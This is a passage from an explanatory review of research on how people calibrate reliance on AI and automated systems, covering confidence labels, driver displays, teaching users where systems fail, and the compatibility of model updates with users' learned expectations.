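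About half of the students (67) also saw a label saying that the adviser was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. The researchers told them that the two levels meant 90% and 60%, and the advice was right that often.

The graph made students better at telling good advice from bad. They also decided faster and found the task less demanding. The confidence labels had no overall effect on any of these measures.

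Students did better with the graph because they accepted more of the right advice, but they didn't reject significantly more of the wrong advice. The graph also set out calculations that they would otherwise have had to do in their heads, so it may have helped mainly by saving them work. The improvement is weaker evidence that people can use a gap in the system's reasoning to catch its errors.

The study was also more likely to detect an effect of the graph than of the labels. Every student worked both with and without the graph, so the researchers could compare students with themselves. To test the labels, they had to compare different students, whose differences in ability could have hidden a small benefit.

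When the adviser was labelled only somewhat confident, students took longer and rejected more advice, both right and wrong. In terms of signal detection theory, the labels changed students' bias (how readily they accepted advice) but not their sensitivity (how well they told right advice from wrong).

A change in bias can still be useful if it comes at the right moments, and confidence labels can help students judge how seriously to take their own doubts. Suppose a student checks each recommendation and finds fault with 70% of the wrong ones and 20% of the right ones. Without labels, the student does best by rejecting whatever seems faulty, which gives the right choice 77.5% of the time. With labels, the student can do this when the adviser is somewhat confident and accept everything when it is highly confident. That gives the right choice 76% of the time in the first case and 90% in the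 second, or 83% overall.

The real students moved in this direction but with no measurable benefit. They may not have moved far enough, or they may have doubted the wrong recommendations. The researchers hoped low confidence would prompt students to study the graph more carefully, so that the two kinds of information would work better together than separately. They found no sign of this.

### When low confidence should change the decision

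Pilots in an earlier experiment benefited more from seeing an automated aid's confidence change. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had pilots use the aid to make decisions about ice on the aircraft. According to *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, some pilots saw a graph of the aid's current confidence, while others knew only its overall reliability. Those who saw the graph were less likely to follow the aid when it was wrong.

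The difference between the two studies may come from how often the low-confidence advice was wrong. The pilots' aid was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high and only 25% of the time when it was low. Rejecting all low-confidence advice was therefore a good rule, and pilots often said they used it. The students' adviser was still right 60% of the time when it was only somewhat confident, so the same rule would have made the students' decisions worse. To benefit from the label, they had to combine it with their own check.

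The pilots' rule also led them to reject the low-confidence advice that was right. A situational cue that separated that quarter of the advice from the rest would have helped them. But McGuirl and Sarter compared changing confidence with a single average reliability figure, so their experiment doesn't show how confidence compares with situational cues.

Lack of time may be another reason why confidence helps in some settings. The researchers who studied the students point out that graded alarms, which have an intermediate level between "ok" and "too high", improved performance in experiments where people had a second task. Someone with no time to check the situation has to rely on the system's summary. The students, however, had up to 25 seconds for each mission and nothing else to do. Nobody has tested this explanation in vehicle management by giving people the same confidence display with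 and without a second task.

### When experts judge the question better than the model does

The studies so far measured how people use cues and confidence. Researchers can also test which of the two better predicts a system's errors. Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) made this comparison possible in *SciPredict*, with 405 questions about the results of experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. They took the questions from papers published after March 2025, so that models would be unlikely to know the answers from training, and turned off web search.

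The researchers tested 15 models, which got between 14% and 26% of the questions right. Human experts, answering questions in their own specialism, got about 20%. The models and experts also rated, from 1 to 5, their confidence in each answer, the question's difficulty, and how feasible it was to predict the result without running the experiment.

The experts' feasibility ratings strongly predicted their own accuracy. They were right about 5% of the time on questions they rated least feasible and about 80% of the time on those they rated most feasible. The models were right about 20% of the time, whatever their confidence or feasibility ratings.

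Models were more accurate on questions that experts considered feasible than on those they considered difficult. The models' own ratings did not reliably track their accuracy. Someone deciding which predictions to trust would therefore have done better to use an expert's rating of the question than the model's rating of its own answer.

This seems to conflict with the mathematics test of Dreyfuss and Raux, in which human difficulty was almost no help in predicting where ChatGPT 3.5 would fail. The difference may be that feasibility depends partly on the question. If the description of an experiment doesn't contain enough information, neither a person nor a model can reliably work out the result. A school mathematics problem always contains enough information, so its difficulty depends much more on who is solving it.

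The format of the questions could also explain some of the ordering. Models did better on multiple-choice questions than on those with numerical answers. If experts also rated multiple-choice questions as more feasible, their ratings would predict the models' accuracy even without any insight into the science. The cue would then be easier to use, since anyone can see whether a question is multiple-choice.

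When Sehwag and colleagues gave models background knowledge selected by experts, the models' accuracy rose by about three points on average, but their confidence hardly changed. A user who knows whether a model was given good background material can therefore judge its accuracy slightly better than from the confidence rating alone.

The comparison is a limited guide to practice. The experts' ratings were available only after they had spent time answering each question, which is much more work than checking the weather. Questions with the highest rating must also have been fairly rare. If experts were right on 80% of them, on at least 5% of the rest and on 20% overall, at most one question in five could have had that rating. Nobody in the study decided whether to rely on a model, so the study shows that useful information was available, but not that people would use it well.

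The models in the test included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and later models may judge their own accuracy better. Predicting the results of new experiments is also a hard test of self-knowledge. The result should not be extended to tasks where models' confidence is known to separate right answers from wrong ones reasonably well.

### Showing drivers how close the limit is

A driver has only seconds to combine the confidence display with the view of the road. In Lee and Pitts's *Sometimes right, sometimes wrong*, a simulator study with 20 participants, drivers made more correct takeover decisions and trusted the car more when the displayed confidence matched the system's reliability. The study compared accurate displays with inaccurate ones, so it doesn't show whether drivers would do better still by also watching for fog or sharp bends.

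*Multimodal interface and reliability displays* (Monsaingeon, Caroux and colleagues, 2023) tested a display that combines a warning level with its cause. As a partially automated car approached one of its limits, a yellow cloud appeared on the instrument panel, followed by a large red one if the car was about to reach the limit. A picture and a short message showed the cause and what the driver should do, such as slow to 85 km/h for a sharp bend.

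A system can work out its reliability for a particular situation without hundreds of recorded failures. For example, lane centring switches off on a bend when the car's sideways acceleration is too high. That acceleration is the square of the car's speed divided by the radius of the bend, so a car with a map of the road can calculate it in advance. Slowing from 90 to 85 km/h reduces it by about 11%, which may be enough to keep the system within its limit.

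The researchers randomly assigned 40 drivers to this interface or a basic one, and had them drive in a simulator once a week for three weeks. Some bends, traffic jams, patches of fog and stretches of worn lane markings made the automation switch off, but most did not. After it had switched off in fog, drivers with the new interface averaged about 0.3 metres from the centre of the lane, compared with 0.43 metres for the others. The interface made no significant difference to driving in the other three situations. Monsaingeon and colleagues report that it improved drivers' knowledge of the automation, but better knowledge did not always lead to better driving.

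The fog result is encouraging, but the clouds may not fully explain it, because the new interface also used sounds and steering wheel vibrations when control passed back to the driver. These could have helped drivers react even if they never looked at the display. The level of warning and its cause also always appeared together, so the study can't show which of them drivers used. Testing versions with only the cloud or only the cause would have separated their effects.

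### When the car doesn't know that it is failing

A car can give this kind of warning only if it detects that it is near a limit. If it fails to notice a pedestrian, its confidence may not drop. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, tried to help drivers with such silent failures by showing them what the car had detected.

They projected the information onto the driver's view of the road. One group of drivers saw coloured boxes around the objects the car had detected, another saw the path it planned to take, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. A missing box around a pedestrian, or a path that led through one, meant that the car was about to make a mistake. As with the students' graph, the cue is a mismatch that the driver has to spot between the situation and how the system represents it. The researchers left out numerical confidence scores to avoid overloading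 people.

Each of the 48 drivers experienced six silent failures in a simulator, in situations such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car or a parked car pulling out. Drivers who saw only the boxes rated their awareness of the situation 0.6 points higher than those who saw neither display, on a scale with a maximum of 7. They also rated it higher than those who saw both the boxes and the path, so more information was not always better.

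Drivers took over successfully in about 85% of the failures, and the type of display had no significant direct effect on this. However, the researchers' calculations show that with only 12 drivers for each type of display, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Darkness and hidden hazards mattered much more than the display. Drivers took over about a second earlier when the hazard was visible from the start than when it was hidden at first, and about 0.6 seconds later at night than by day.

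Wang and colleagues suggest that the displays improve takeovers indirectly, by making drivers more aware. Awareness was associated with successful takeovers, but drivers rated their awareness after each event. Someone who has just avoided a pedestrian may well report having been more aware than someone who has just hit one. Measuring awareness before the outcome would give stronger evidence.

More worryingly, drivers who saw the planned path trusted the car about 16 points more than those who saw no display, and those who saw both the path and the boxes trusted it about 21 points more, even though the car failed in every event. Seeing a car's planned path may reassure people even when the plan is wrong. Designers therefore can't take higher trust as a sign that a display helps drivers notice failures.

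### When the displayed cue is wrong

Information about what the car has detected can also be wrong even when the car drives correctly. In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2025) showed 232 people videos of a simulated autonomous car that always drove correctly and explained its behaviour in text and speech. The explanation was accurate in one version of each video, gave the wrong reason in another, and gave both the wrong action and the wrong reason in a third. In the third version, for example, the car might brake for a pedestrian but announce that it was merging right because of a cyclist.

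| | Accurate explanation | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the car's driving (0–10) | 5.2 | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| Comfort with relying on the car (0–10) | 4.6 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| Would rely on the car rather than take control | 37% | 24% | 16% |

The confidence in the table is the viewers' own, since the car displayed none. Wrong explanations lowered viewers' opinion of the driving, even though it was identical in all three versions. This surprised Kaufman and colleagues, but it can be reasonable. If the system that controls the car also writes the explanations, mistaking a pedestrian for a cyclist suggests that it is bad at recognizing what is on the road, and a similar error could affect the driving next time. If a separate program writes the explanations, the mistake is much weaker evidence about the driving. The viewers could not know which was the case.

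The viewers also took the situation into account. Fewer of them wanted to rely on the car in scenes they rated as more dangerous. That makes sense even if the car is equally reliable everywhere, because people need more confidence in the car when an error could do more harm. More of them wanted to rely on it in scenes they rated as harder to drive in, perhaps because they doubted they could do better themselves. The separate effects of danger and difficulty are uncertain, since dangerous scenes tended to be difficult too and the analysis covered only 24 scenes. The viewers were also mostly young, and they watched short videos with no car to control.

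## Can people be taught where a system fails?

People who learn from experience where a system fails have to see it fail first. This takes a long time when failures are rare, and it is dangerous on a motorway. Teaching might let people skip this stage. A teacher could warn them that the system makes mistakes, describe the conditions in which it makes them, or have them practise on examples chosen to reveal those conditions.

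### Warning people that a system can be wrong

A general warning is the easiest to produce, because its author doesn't need to know where the system fails. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested such warnings in three experiments. Participants judged whether pictures of invented tissue samples showed a disease, which depended on whether most of the cells were dark or light. A simulated AI recommended an answer for each of the first 60 samples and was wrong about ten, all with the same 60–40 mix of colours. Participants then classified 25 samples without the AI, including five with that mix.

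In the first experiment, some students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some that 80% were correct, and the rest read nothing about its accuracy. The other two experiments used a vaguer message, that AI systems are not infallible and can be biased. The table shows how often people misclassified samples with the mix that the AI got wrong. (The figures for the second experiment are averages over two versions of the task.)

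| Experiment | What participants read | Errors with the AI | Errors afterwards, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 people) | 20% wrong | 13% | 7% |
| | 80% correct | 20% | 13% |
| | Nothing about errors | 29% | 19% |
| 2 (198 people) | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| | Nothing about errors | 30% | 28% |
| 3 (243 people) | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| | Nothing about errors | 35% | 24% |
| | General warning, but never any AI | 4% | 6% |

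The warning seemed very effective in the second experiment, but when the third repeated it with the same message, warned participants made almost as many errors as unwarned participants while the AI was on. People who worked alone made hardly any, so the AI was causing mistakes that people could easily have avoided.

Vicente and Matute conclude that it is better to emphasise a system's errors than its accuracy. In their first experiment, the "20% wrong" group did better than the "80% correct" group, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the third experiment, once the AI was off, unwarned participants did significantly worse than people who had never used it, while warned participants did not. Vicente and Matute conclude from this that the warning stopped people from copying the AI's mistakes later. That benefit is also uncertain, because the direct comparison between warned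 and unwarned participants (15% against 24%) was not significant.

Participants in the third experiment failed even though most of those who used the AI knew it made mistakes. More than 80% of these users said they had noticed errors, and on average they put its error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%. They needed a reason to look harder at samples with a narrow majority of one colour, which the warning did not provide.

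### Describing the conditions

People can learn when to be careful from a description of the conditions in which a system fails. In a simulation reported in *Effects of training operators on situation-specific automation reliability* (Masalonis, 2003), air traffic controllers used an automated aid for detecting conflicts between aircraft. The aid was very reliable in normal traffic but less so in "free flight" scenarios, where some aircraft left their flight plans. Before the experiment, one group learned about this weakness in a short training session.

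The trained controllers trusted the aid less in free flight, as intended, but their overall performance was no better. They detected more of the real conflicts but also reported more that weren't there, so the training had shifted their bias toward reporting conflicts. That shift may be desirable when a missed conflict could end in a collision. But a controller who knows the aid is weak in free flight still has to work out which of its judgments are wrong.

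Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) recruited 225 crowd workers for three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds (*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*). Each task had three groups of about 25 people. One group worked alone, one saw a simulated AI's answers, and one saw both the answers and descriptions of the AI's weaknesses. Everyone judged 30 cases. The AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary cases, but on only two of five cases in one area of weakness and one of five in another.

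The descriptions appeared beside the ten cases from the weak groups. They stated, for example, that the AI was 20% accurate for that type of case, or that it confused two classes 80% of the time.

| Task | The AI's weak groups | Overall accuracy with descriptions | Accuracy on the weak groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews | Reviews under 50 words; reviews with more than three exclamation marks | Higher than without AI | No significant difference |
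| Satellite images | Clouds and glaciers; meadows and golf courses | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Birds | Two kinds of wren; two kinds of woodpecker | Higher than without AI | Higher for woodpeckers than with the AI's answers alone |

Descriptions did not significantly raise overall accuracy in any task compared with showing the AI's answers alone. The groups were so small that the study could have missed a modest benefit. Accuracy on satellite images had little room to improve, because people working alone were already right about 90% of the time and could spot the AI's errors unprompted.

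People could tell the two woodpecker species apart on their own, but did worse when they saw only the AI's answers. When they also saw the description, they did as well as they had on their own.

The result for reviews is more surprising. The AI was right 20% of the time on reviews with many exclamation marks. Because a review is either genuine or fake, choosing the opposite answer would have been right 80% of the time, compared with 56% for people working alone. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that participants didn't know whether to override the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong. Telling them to choose the opposite answer might have worked better than giving them a percentage.

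The researchers also told everyone who used the AI that it was 90% accurate, but it was right in only 73% of the cases those participants saw. This doesn't bias the comparison between the two groups with AI, but descriptions might matter less to people who haven't been told such a high figure.

### Practising on chosen examples

Participants in that study saw descriptions beside the cases where the system was weak, so they did not have to recognise those cases themselves. Without such labels, people have to spot the conditions on their own, and practice may help.

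Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, designed a way to choose the examples. They assume that people who learn from an example whether to use the AI will apply that lesson to all cases within some distance of it. When a case is close to several examples, people follow a weighted vote of the lessons, in which more similar examples count for more. When no example is close, people do what they would have done without the lessons.

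A program then searches past cases for which it knows the right answer, the AI's answer and how well people do alone. It tries each case as an example, with different distances, and picks the combination that would prevent the most errors. It repeats this until it has enough examples, each time allowing for what the learner already knows. If learners behave as assumed and every case within the chosen distance calls for the same lesson, then

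errors left ≤ (1 − 1/*e*) × errors left by the best possible set + (1/*e*) × errors without teaching

where *e* is about 2.72. If an untaught person would make 30 errors and the best set of examples would leave 10, the program's set leaves at most about 17.

To test the method, the researchers asked 150 crowd workers questions about passages from Wikipedia. The passages covered 11 topics, and a simulated AI was always right on some topics and always wrong on others. One group of 50 practised on nine examples from different topics. After answering each one, they saw the right answer, the AI's answer, and two related passages that called for opposite decisions, which marked the edge of the region. They also saw the region's most characteristic words, then wrote down a rule they could consult during the test.

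The taught group scored 58.2 out of 100 for how closely their answers matched the right ones, compared with 57.6 for an untaught group. But only the untaught group could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. Teaching may therefore have made up for not seeing the answer. The experiment doesn't show how much teaching would help people who can see the answers, as most users can.

Only 25 of the 50 taught participants wrote the right rules. Others wrote rules that were irrelevant, too narrow or too broad, such as that the AI was good at questions about people when it was good only at questions about musicians. Those who wrote the right rules scored 62.8, and the rest scored 53.5. Some of that gap may be because careful people both write better rules and answer questions better. In a third group, which practised on examples chosen by another method and did not see the contrasting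 passages, only 14 of 50 wrote the right rules. The choice and presentation of examples therefore seem to matter.

### Finding the rules and putting them into words

Half of the learners had missed the lesson, so the next step was to write it out for them. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) automated the whole process, from finding the system's weak spots to describing them.

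The process begins with data on how people do the task alone, and on when they choose to use the AI if nobody has trained them. A neural network turns each case into a list of numbers, which places similar cases close together, as on a map. The program then searches this map for a region in which a simple rule, either "use the AI" or "ignore the AI", would improve most on what people already do:

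gain = errors people make in the region now − errors they would make by following the rule

Suppose a region contains 100 images, of which the AI gets 90 right and people get 70 right. If people currently trust their own judgment there, the rule "use the AI" would reduce their errors from 30 to 10, a gain of 20. If they already use the AI for all 100, the gain is zero. The program therefore concentrates on lessons that people haven't already learned. Each region must also be neither too small nor too large, and the same rule must suit most of the cases in it.

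To describe a region, a language model receives captions for 15 images inside it and five outside, and writes a sentence that distinguishes the two groups. The program looks for the image outside the region that best fits this sentence and the image inside that fits it worst. The model uses these counterexamples to revise the sentence. In one case, it first described a region as highways at night in various weather. After a counterexample showed a busy city street at night, it added that the roads were clear of traffic. The captions had not mentioned this because they only listed cars that were present.

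Finally, people take a lesson on each region. They judge one case from it with the AI's help and learn whether they and the AI were right. They then see the region's description, the rule, how well people and the AI do there, and a gallery of other cases. At the end, they repeat the lessons whose cases they got wrong.

Mozannar and colleagues tested these lessons on two tasks, with 50 people in each group. In one task, people looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs of roads. In the other, they answered multiple-choice questions with the help of GPT-3.5, which is now an old model.

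| | Traffic lights | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| People with AI, rules shown beside the cases but no lessons | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| People with AI, lessons and rules | 79.9% | 73.7% |

Lessons raised accuracy on traffic lights by 5.4 points compared with people who had the AI but no lessons. This was the only significant improvement over that group in either task. People who had taken the lessons needed about six seconds per image, compared with eight for those who hadn't.

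This is the best evidence here that teaching can work with a real system, but it is less clear which part of the lessons helped. Another group practised with feedback on examples chosen by a different program, without descriptions, and scored 80.4%. Because this group did not improve significantly, the researchers infer that familiarity with the task was not enough. However, the 2.2-point gap between the two kinds of practice could easily be due to chance.

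Even the groups without lessons received some teaching, because everyone saw a card that gave the AI's accuracy for several kinds of image. The 5.4 points therefore measure what lessons add to a short description. Parts of that description were hard to use because they grouped images by the number of traffic lights, and a person who already knew that number would not need the AI. The card gave the AI's accuracy as 90% for images with more than five traffic lights, 62% for those with one to four, and 86% for those with none.

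The lessons may have failed with the questions because people got only 53% right by themselves. The researchers had deliberately included subjects in which GPT-3.5 was weak, but even there people may have done no better than the AI. GPT-3.5 also explained its answers and sometimes wrote that a question couldn't be answered from the information given, so people could already tell when to be careful.

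### Training drivers

Pilots have long practised emergencies in simulators. Miller (2022), in *Simulated Extreme Experiential Training for Engaging Automation with*, proposes similar training for drivers who are new to a driver assistance system. Some drivers would practise only routine situations. Others would also face ice, fog, debris and pedestrians, and would see the system miss hazards and react to hazards that weren't there. About a month later, all would drive in routine and extreme situations, including some they had not practised.

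Miller predicts that the broader training will give drivers a more accurate mental model and better-calibrated trust, but reports no results. The month's delay is a strength of the design, since the drivers in Beggiato and colleagues' study forgot limits they had only read about. Miller would also ask drivers what the system can and can't do. Their answers would help show whether they had learned its limits or had just become quicker to take control, as may have happened in the Munich simulator.

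Miller also wants drivers to learn when to leave the system alone. The paper cites research that found some drivers were so surprised by how antilock brakes behaved that they accidentally kept them from working. A course that covered only failures could leave drivers too ready to intervene.

### Must designers know the failures in advance?

One objection to teaching is that nobody can teach people about a failure they don't know about. Cabrera and colleagues avoided this problem by deciding where the AI would fail. Mozannar and colleagues did the same in the 2021 study, after they examined one of the best real systems for the same questions and found only a few small regions of error. If a system's errors are scattered like this, there may be little to teach beyond its average accuracy.

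The traffic-light study is the best evidence against the objection. It used a real AI, and the program found regions that nobody had specified beforehand. But designers still need many cases with known answers, and they need to know where people go wrong. In the 2021 simulations, learners who had seen 30 examples fell about 6 points short of always choosing correctly between themselves and the AI. When the program had no information about the learner's own weaknesses, the shortfall was 13 points, not much better than the 17 points without teaching.

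The search can also miss failures. In tests of the later program, a region had to contain at least 1% of the cases, so a rarer failure would go unnoticed unless it was part of a larger pattern. In another test, the program had to recover regions planted in simulated data. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, it scored 0.02 for road images, 0.07 for everyday photographs and 0.17 for questions. A rule can be useful without matching the true region exactly, as long as it recommends the right action most of the time, but a list of such rules shouldn't be taken as an accurate account of where the system fails.

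According to Cabrera and colleagues, designers may leave a known failure unfixed because a fix often causes new errors elsewhere, and because the data needed for it, such as recordings of accents from around the world, can be expensive or hard to find. They also suggest collecting failure reports from users, which could reveal some failures the designers had missed. But users can't report errors they don't notice, and those are the errors that most need a warning.

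### Does a list make people careless about everything else?

The other objection is that people who have learned a list of failures may stop looking for others. Neither of the two teaching programs accounts for this, because both are designed on the assumption that people will behave as before outside the taught regions.

Some evidence goes against that assumption. Masalonis found that trained controllers reported accepting the aid's judgments without question more often in general, although they trusted it less in free flight. Cabrera and colleagues similarly believe that descriptions led people to rely more on the AI in cases without a description. Their evidence is weak, since the significant differences they report for those cases come from comparisons with people who had no AI.

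Relying more on a system outside its listed weak spots can be perfectly sensible. If a system's overall accuracy is *A*, and a share *s* of cases is on the list with accuracy *a*, then its accuracy on the remaining cases is

(*A* − *sa*)/(1 − *s*).

In the study by Cabrera and colleagues, the AI was right in 73% of all cases but only 30% of the third covered by the list. It was therefore right in about 95% of the rest, so people with the list had good reason to accept its answers there. Masalonis likewise notes that the controllers' acceptance was generally appropriate. But people may treat 95% as 100%, which is dangerous when a single error can be disastrous.

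Finding out whether they do would require comparing how often taught and untaught people catch an error that isn't on the list. Cabrera's participants each saw one such error, but the reported accuracy combines all 20 unlisted cases.

The 2021 study comes closer, because its nine examples left out two of the 11 topics. On those two, taught participants used the AI for 47% of questions and untaught participants for 43%. On the other nine, the figures were 56% and 49%. Teaching therefore doesn't seem to have made people especially reliant on the AI for topics outside their lessons. However, when taught participants used the AI, its answers scored 43 on the omitted topics and 51 on the others, while for untaught participants the scores were almost equal (57 and 58). Taught participants may have been worse at choosing when to rely on the AI on the omitted topics, but those topics had so few questions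 that the difference could be due to chance.

A list might also distract people from a more general pattern. In the bird task, one participant who had seen no descriptions remarked that the AI was good at the main class of bird but could get the sub-class wrong. That rule covers the wrens, the woodpeckers and other close relatives that nobody has listed. Cabrera and colleagues noticed more such comments from people without descriptions, though this is based on an informal reading of what participants wrote. A teacher could state the general rule, use the woodpeckers as an example, and then test people on two similar species that the lesson had not mentioned.

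## How can a system's failures be kept predictable?

What people have learned about a system's failures can become wrong when the developer releases a new version. For example, the hospital system from the first section is 98% accurate but errs on elderly patients. Bansal and colleagues imagine that it replaces a 95% accurate version, which a doctor has learned over a year to trust on those patients. The doctor doesn't know about the new errors, and may make worse decisions for these patients with the more accurate system.

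### Counting new errors

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, proposed judging an update by its compatibility with users' earlier experience as well as by its accuracy. Their compatibility score is the share of the cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right:

*C* = cases both versions get right / cases the old version gets right

A score of 1 means the update introduces no new errors. In an invented example, the old version is right on 80 of 100 cases and the new version is right on 90.

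| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Old version wrong | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The compatibility score is 72/80 = 0.90. Suppose the payoffs are the same as in the assembly-line game, where a user gains 4 cents for accepting a right output and loses 16 for accepting a wrong one. A user who knows the old error boundary perfectly accepts the 80 cases the old system gets right and computes the other 20, earning 80 × 4 = 320 cents. If the user makes the same choices after the update, they earn 72 × 4 − 8 × 16 = 160 cents. The update halves both the system's errors and the user's earnings. Fixing 18 of the old errors doesn't help, because the user still computes those cases.

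A user who had learned nothing and accepted every output would now earn 200 cents, more than a user who still relied on the old boundary. A user who had learned the new boundary would earn 360 cents.

In this example, the score is 0.90 because the new version is right on 90% of the cases the old version got right. It is also right on 90% of the cases the old version got wrong, so the old version's successes no longer predict where the new one will be right. Developers should compare the score with the new version's overall accuracy, because users' old knowledge still helps them tell good outputs from bad only if the score exceeds it.

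The score also counts every new error equally, whether or not it affects anyone. Bansal and colleagues define a narrower kind of compatibility that covers only the cases where a particular user trusted the old version. If the doctor had always checked elderly patients herself, new errors on those patients would do no harm. But developers with many users can't easily track what each one trusts, so the general score is more practical.

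### What an update did to players

Bansal and colleagues tested how updates affect people by having workers play the assembly-line game for 150 objects. For the first 75, Marvin, the game's AI, was right 80% of the time. The researchers then replaced it with a version that was right 85% of the time.

For one group, the rule describing Marvin's errors stayed the same. A second group got a compatible update. If Marvin had been wrong about blue squares, for example, it might now be wrong only about small ones. A third group got an incompatible update, after which Marvin failed on some objects it had got right before.

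Compatible updates raised players' scores. Players with the incompatible update had a more accurate Marvin than players whose Marvin had never changed, but they did worse.

The payoffs help explain this. A player who knows the boundary earns an average of 3.2 cents per object when the system is 80% accurate and 3.4 cents when it is 85% accurate. Over the 75 objects after the update, the player therefore earns at most 15 cents more with the better version. Accepting one wrong recommendation costs 16 cents, so a single extra mistake while relearning the boundary would wipe out the gain.

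Over a longer game, players would earn more with the more accurate version. A player who accepted three wrong recommendations while relearning would lose 48 cents and need 240 objects to earn it back. The damage from an incompatible update therefore depends on how soon the next one arrives.

### Training a model to avoid new errors

Bansal and colleagues also checked whether ordinary training produces compatible updates. They built models to predict whether convicts would reoffend, whether borrowers would default and whether hospital patients would die. They trained each old version on 200 examples and each new one on 5,000. The table gives performance as the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing would score 0.50.

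| Prediction | Type of model | Old performance | New performance | Compatibility score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Default | Logistic regression | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Death in hospital | Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Reoffending | Neural network | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Default | Neural network | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Death in hospital | Neural network | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

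Every update improved performance, but the new versions failed on 24% to 60% of the cases the old ones had got right. These updates increased the training data from 200 examples to 5,000, which is a very large jump, so routine updates may be less disruptive.

Developers normally train such a model by minimising its loss, *L*, which is larger when the model gives the right answer a lower probability. Bansal and colleagues add a penalty for new errors, which they call dissonance:

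new loss = *L* + *λ* × *D*

*D* equals *L* for a case the old version got right and zero for any other case. The developer chooses the weight *λ*. If *λ* is 1, a mistake on a case the old version got right counts twice as much as the same mistake elsewhere, and if *λ* is 0, training is the same as usual.

The researchers also tried two penalties that pushed the new model to imitate the old one's probabilities. These worked less well, because the old model was less accurate and its probabilities were poorly calibrated.

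Improving compatibility lowers accuracy. As the researchers increased the penalty's weight, compatibility at first improved with little loss of performance, but further improvements required larger losses. Developers can therefore probably avoid some new errors with little loss of accuracy, but not all of them. The evidence that this helps people is indirect, because Marvin's errors followed rules that the researchers had chosen, and none of the players used a model trained with the penalty.

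*MUSCLE* (2024), a paper on updating language models, goes further than the compatibility score by arguing that when a new version can't give a better answer, it should at least stay consistent with what users expect. This could help someone who has learned to work around a particular mistake, like the StarCraft players who drew enemies away from the corner where their agent failed, but it doesn't help users who don't know that the answer is wrong.

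### When chatbots and cars change

New errors also appear when developers update language models. Sheng and Lu (2026) call these errors negative flips in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*. The negative flip rate is 1 − *C*, where *C* is the compatibility score, so a score of 0.90 means a flip rate of 10%.

In one example, the old version of a model correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but the new version named the howler monkey. In another, a teacher has five classes each weekday and eight on Saturday, with 15 students per class who pay $15 each. The old version gave the correct weekly total, $7,425. The new version gave $2,925, the total if only one weekday is counted.

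Sheng and Lu picked these examples after seeing the results, but flips were not rare. Across five updates, the old versions solved between 43 and 125 of the short programming problems analyzed. The new versions failed on 10 to 17 of those, so at least 8% flipped in every update. The old version's low confidence did not fully explain which answers flipped, so users can't assume that only low-confidence answers will change.

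The researchers tested small models that anyone can download and turned off extended reasoning where a model offered it, so flip rates for the largest commercial chatbots may be quite different. They also set each model to always give its most probable output. Many chatbots choose their output partly at random, so a user may see a right answer turn wrong without any update.

Training a language model to match people's preferences can also introduce new errors. *FlipGuard* (2024) proposes a way to limit them.

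Evidence on how people react to such changes is limited. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, studied a much simpler case, in which an agent collects coloured balls on a grid while avoiding lava. In each of five rounds, participants corrected the agent's moves and received an updated agent. Participants who chose between the old and new agents were told beforehand that the update might have made the agent worse.

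One group received only a notice that the agent had changed. The others watched the old and new agents side by side on the board they had just given feedback on, a random board, or the board where the two agents' scores differed most. Participants tended to assume that their feedback had helped. Seeing the board with the biggest score difference made them significantly better at telling whether the agent had improved, especially when it had got worse.

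Unlike chatbot users, the participants had corrected the agent themselves, which gave them a reason to expect it to improve. The method also requires developers to know how well both versions do in each situation. They could test this for a programming assistant, but it would be much harder for a chatbot that gives personal advice.

Cars raise the same problem. Bansal and colleagues mention Tesla's remote updates to Autopilot as an example. An update might make a car better on motorways but worse at one kind of junction. A driver who has crossed such a junction safely 50 times has good reason to expect the car to cope, and may first learn of the change from a near miss. If the new failure occurs only in thick fog, the next update may arrive before the driver has seen the failure.

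Developers could teach users about each update, but Bansal and colleagues doubt that this is always practical. Updates may be frequent and change many cases, and often nobody can summarise the changes in terms people understand. Updates that avoid new errors would leave users with less to relearn.

### A more accurate system or simpler failures?

Developers face a similar choice when they first build a system. Druce and colleagues suggest that people may work better with a simple, consistent AI than with a more capable but complicated one. They did not compare the two kinds of agent, but they did simplify their own StarCraft task. Agents in the first scenario needed such varied strategies that the researchers thought it impossible to explain the strategies adequately to non-experts in about an hour.

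The payoffs show how much accuracy would be worth giving up. Suppose the user can recognise every failure of a simple system in advance, but none of a complex system's failures. As before, *g* is the gain from accepting a right output, *l* is the loss from accepting a wrong one, and doing the task oneself earns nothing. Each failure of the simple system costs the user only the missed gain, *g*. Each failure of the complex system costs *g* + *l*, because the user accepts the wrong output. The simple system is therefore better if

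its error rate < (1 + *l*/*g*) × the complex system's error rate.

In the assembly-line game, it can make up to five times as many errors. The next table shows how accurate the complex system must be to match a simple one that is right 85% of the time.

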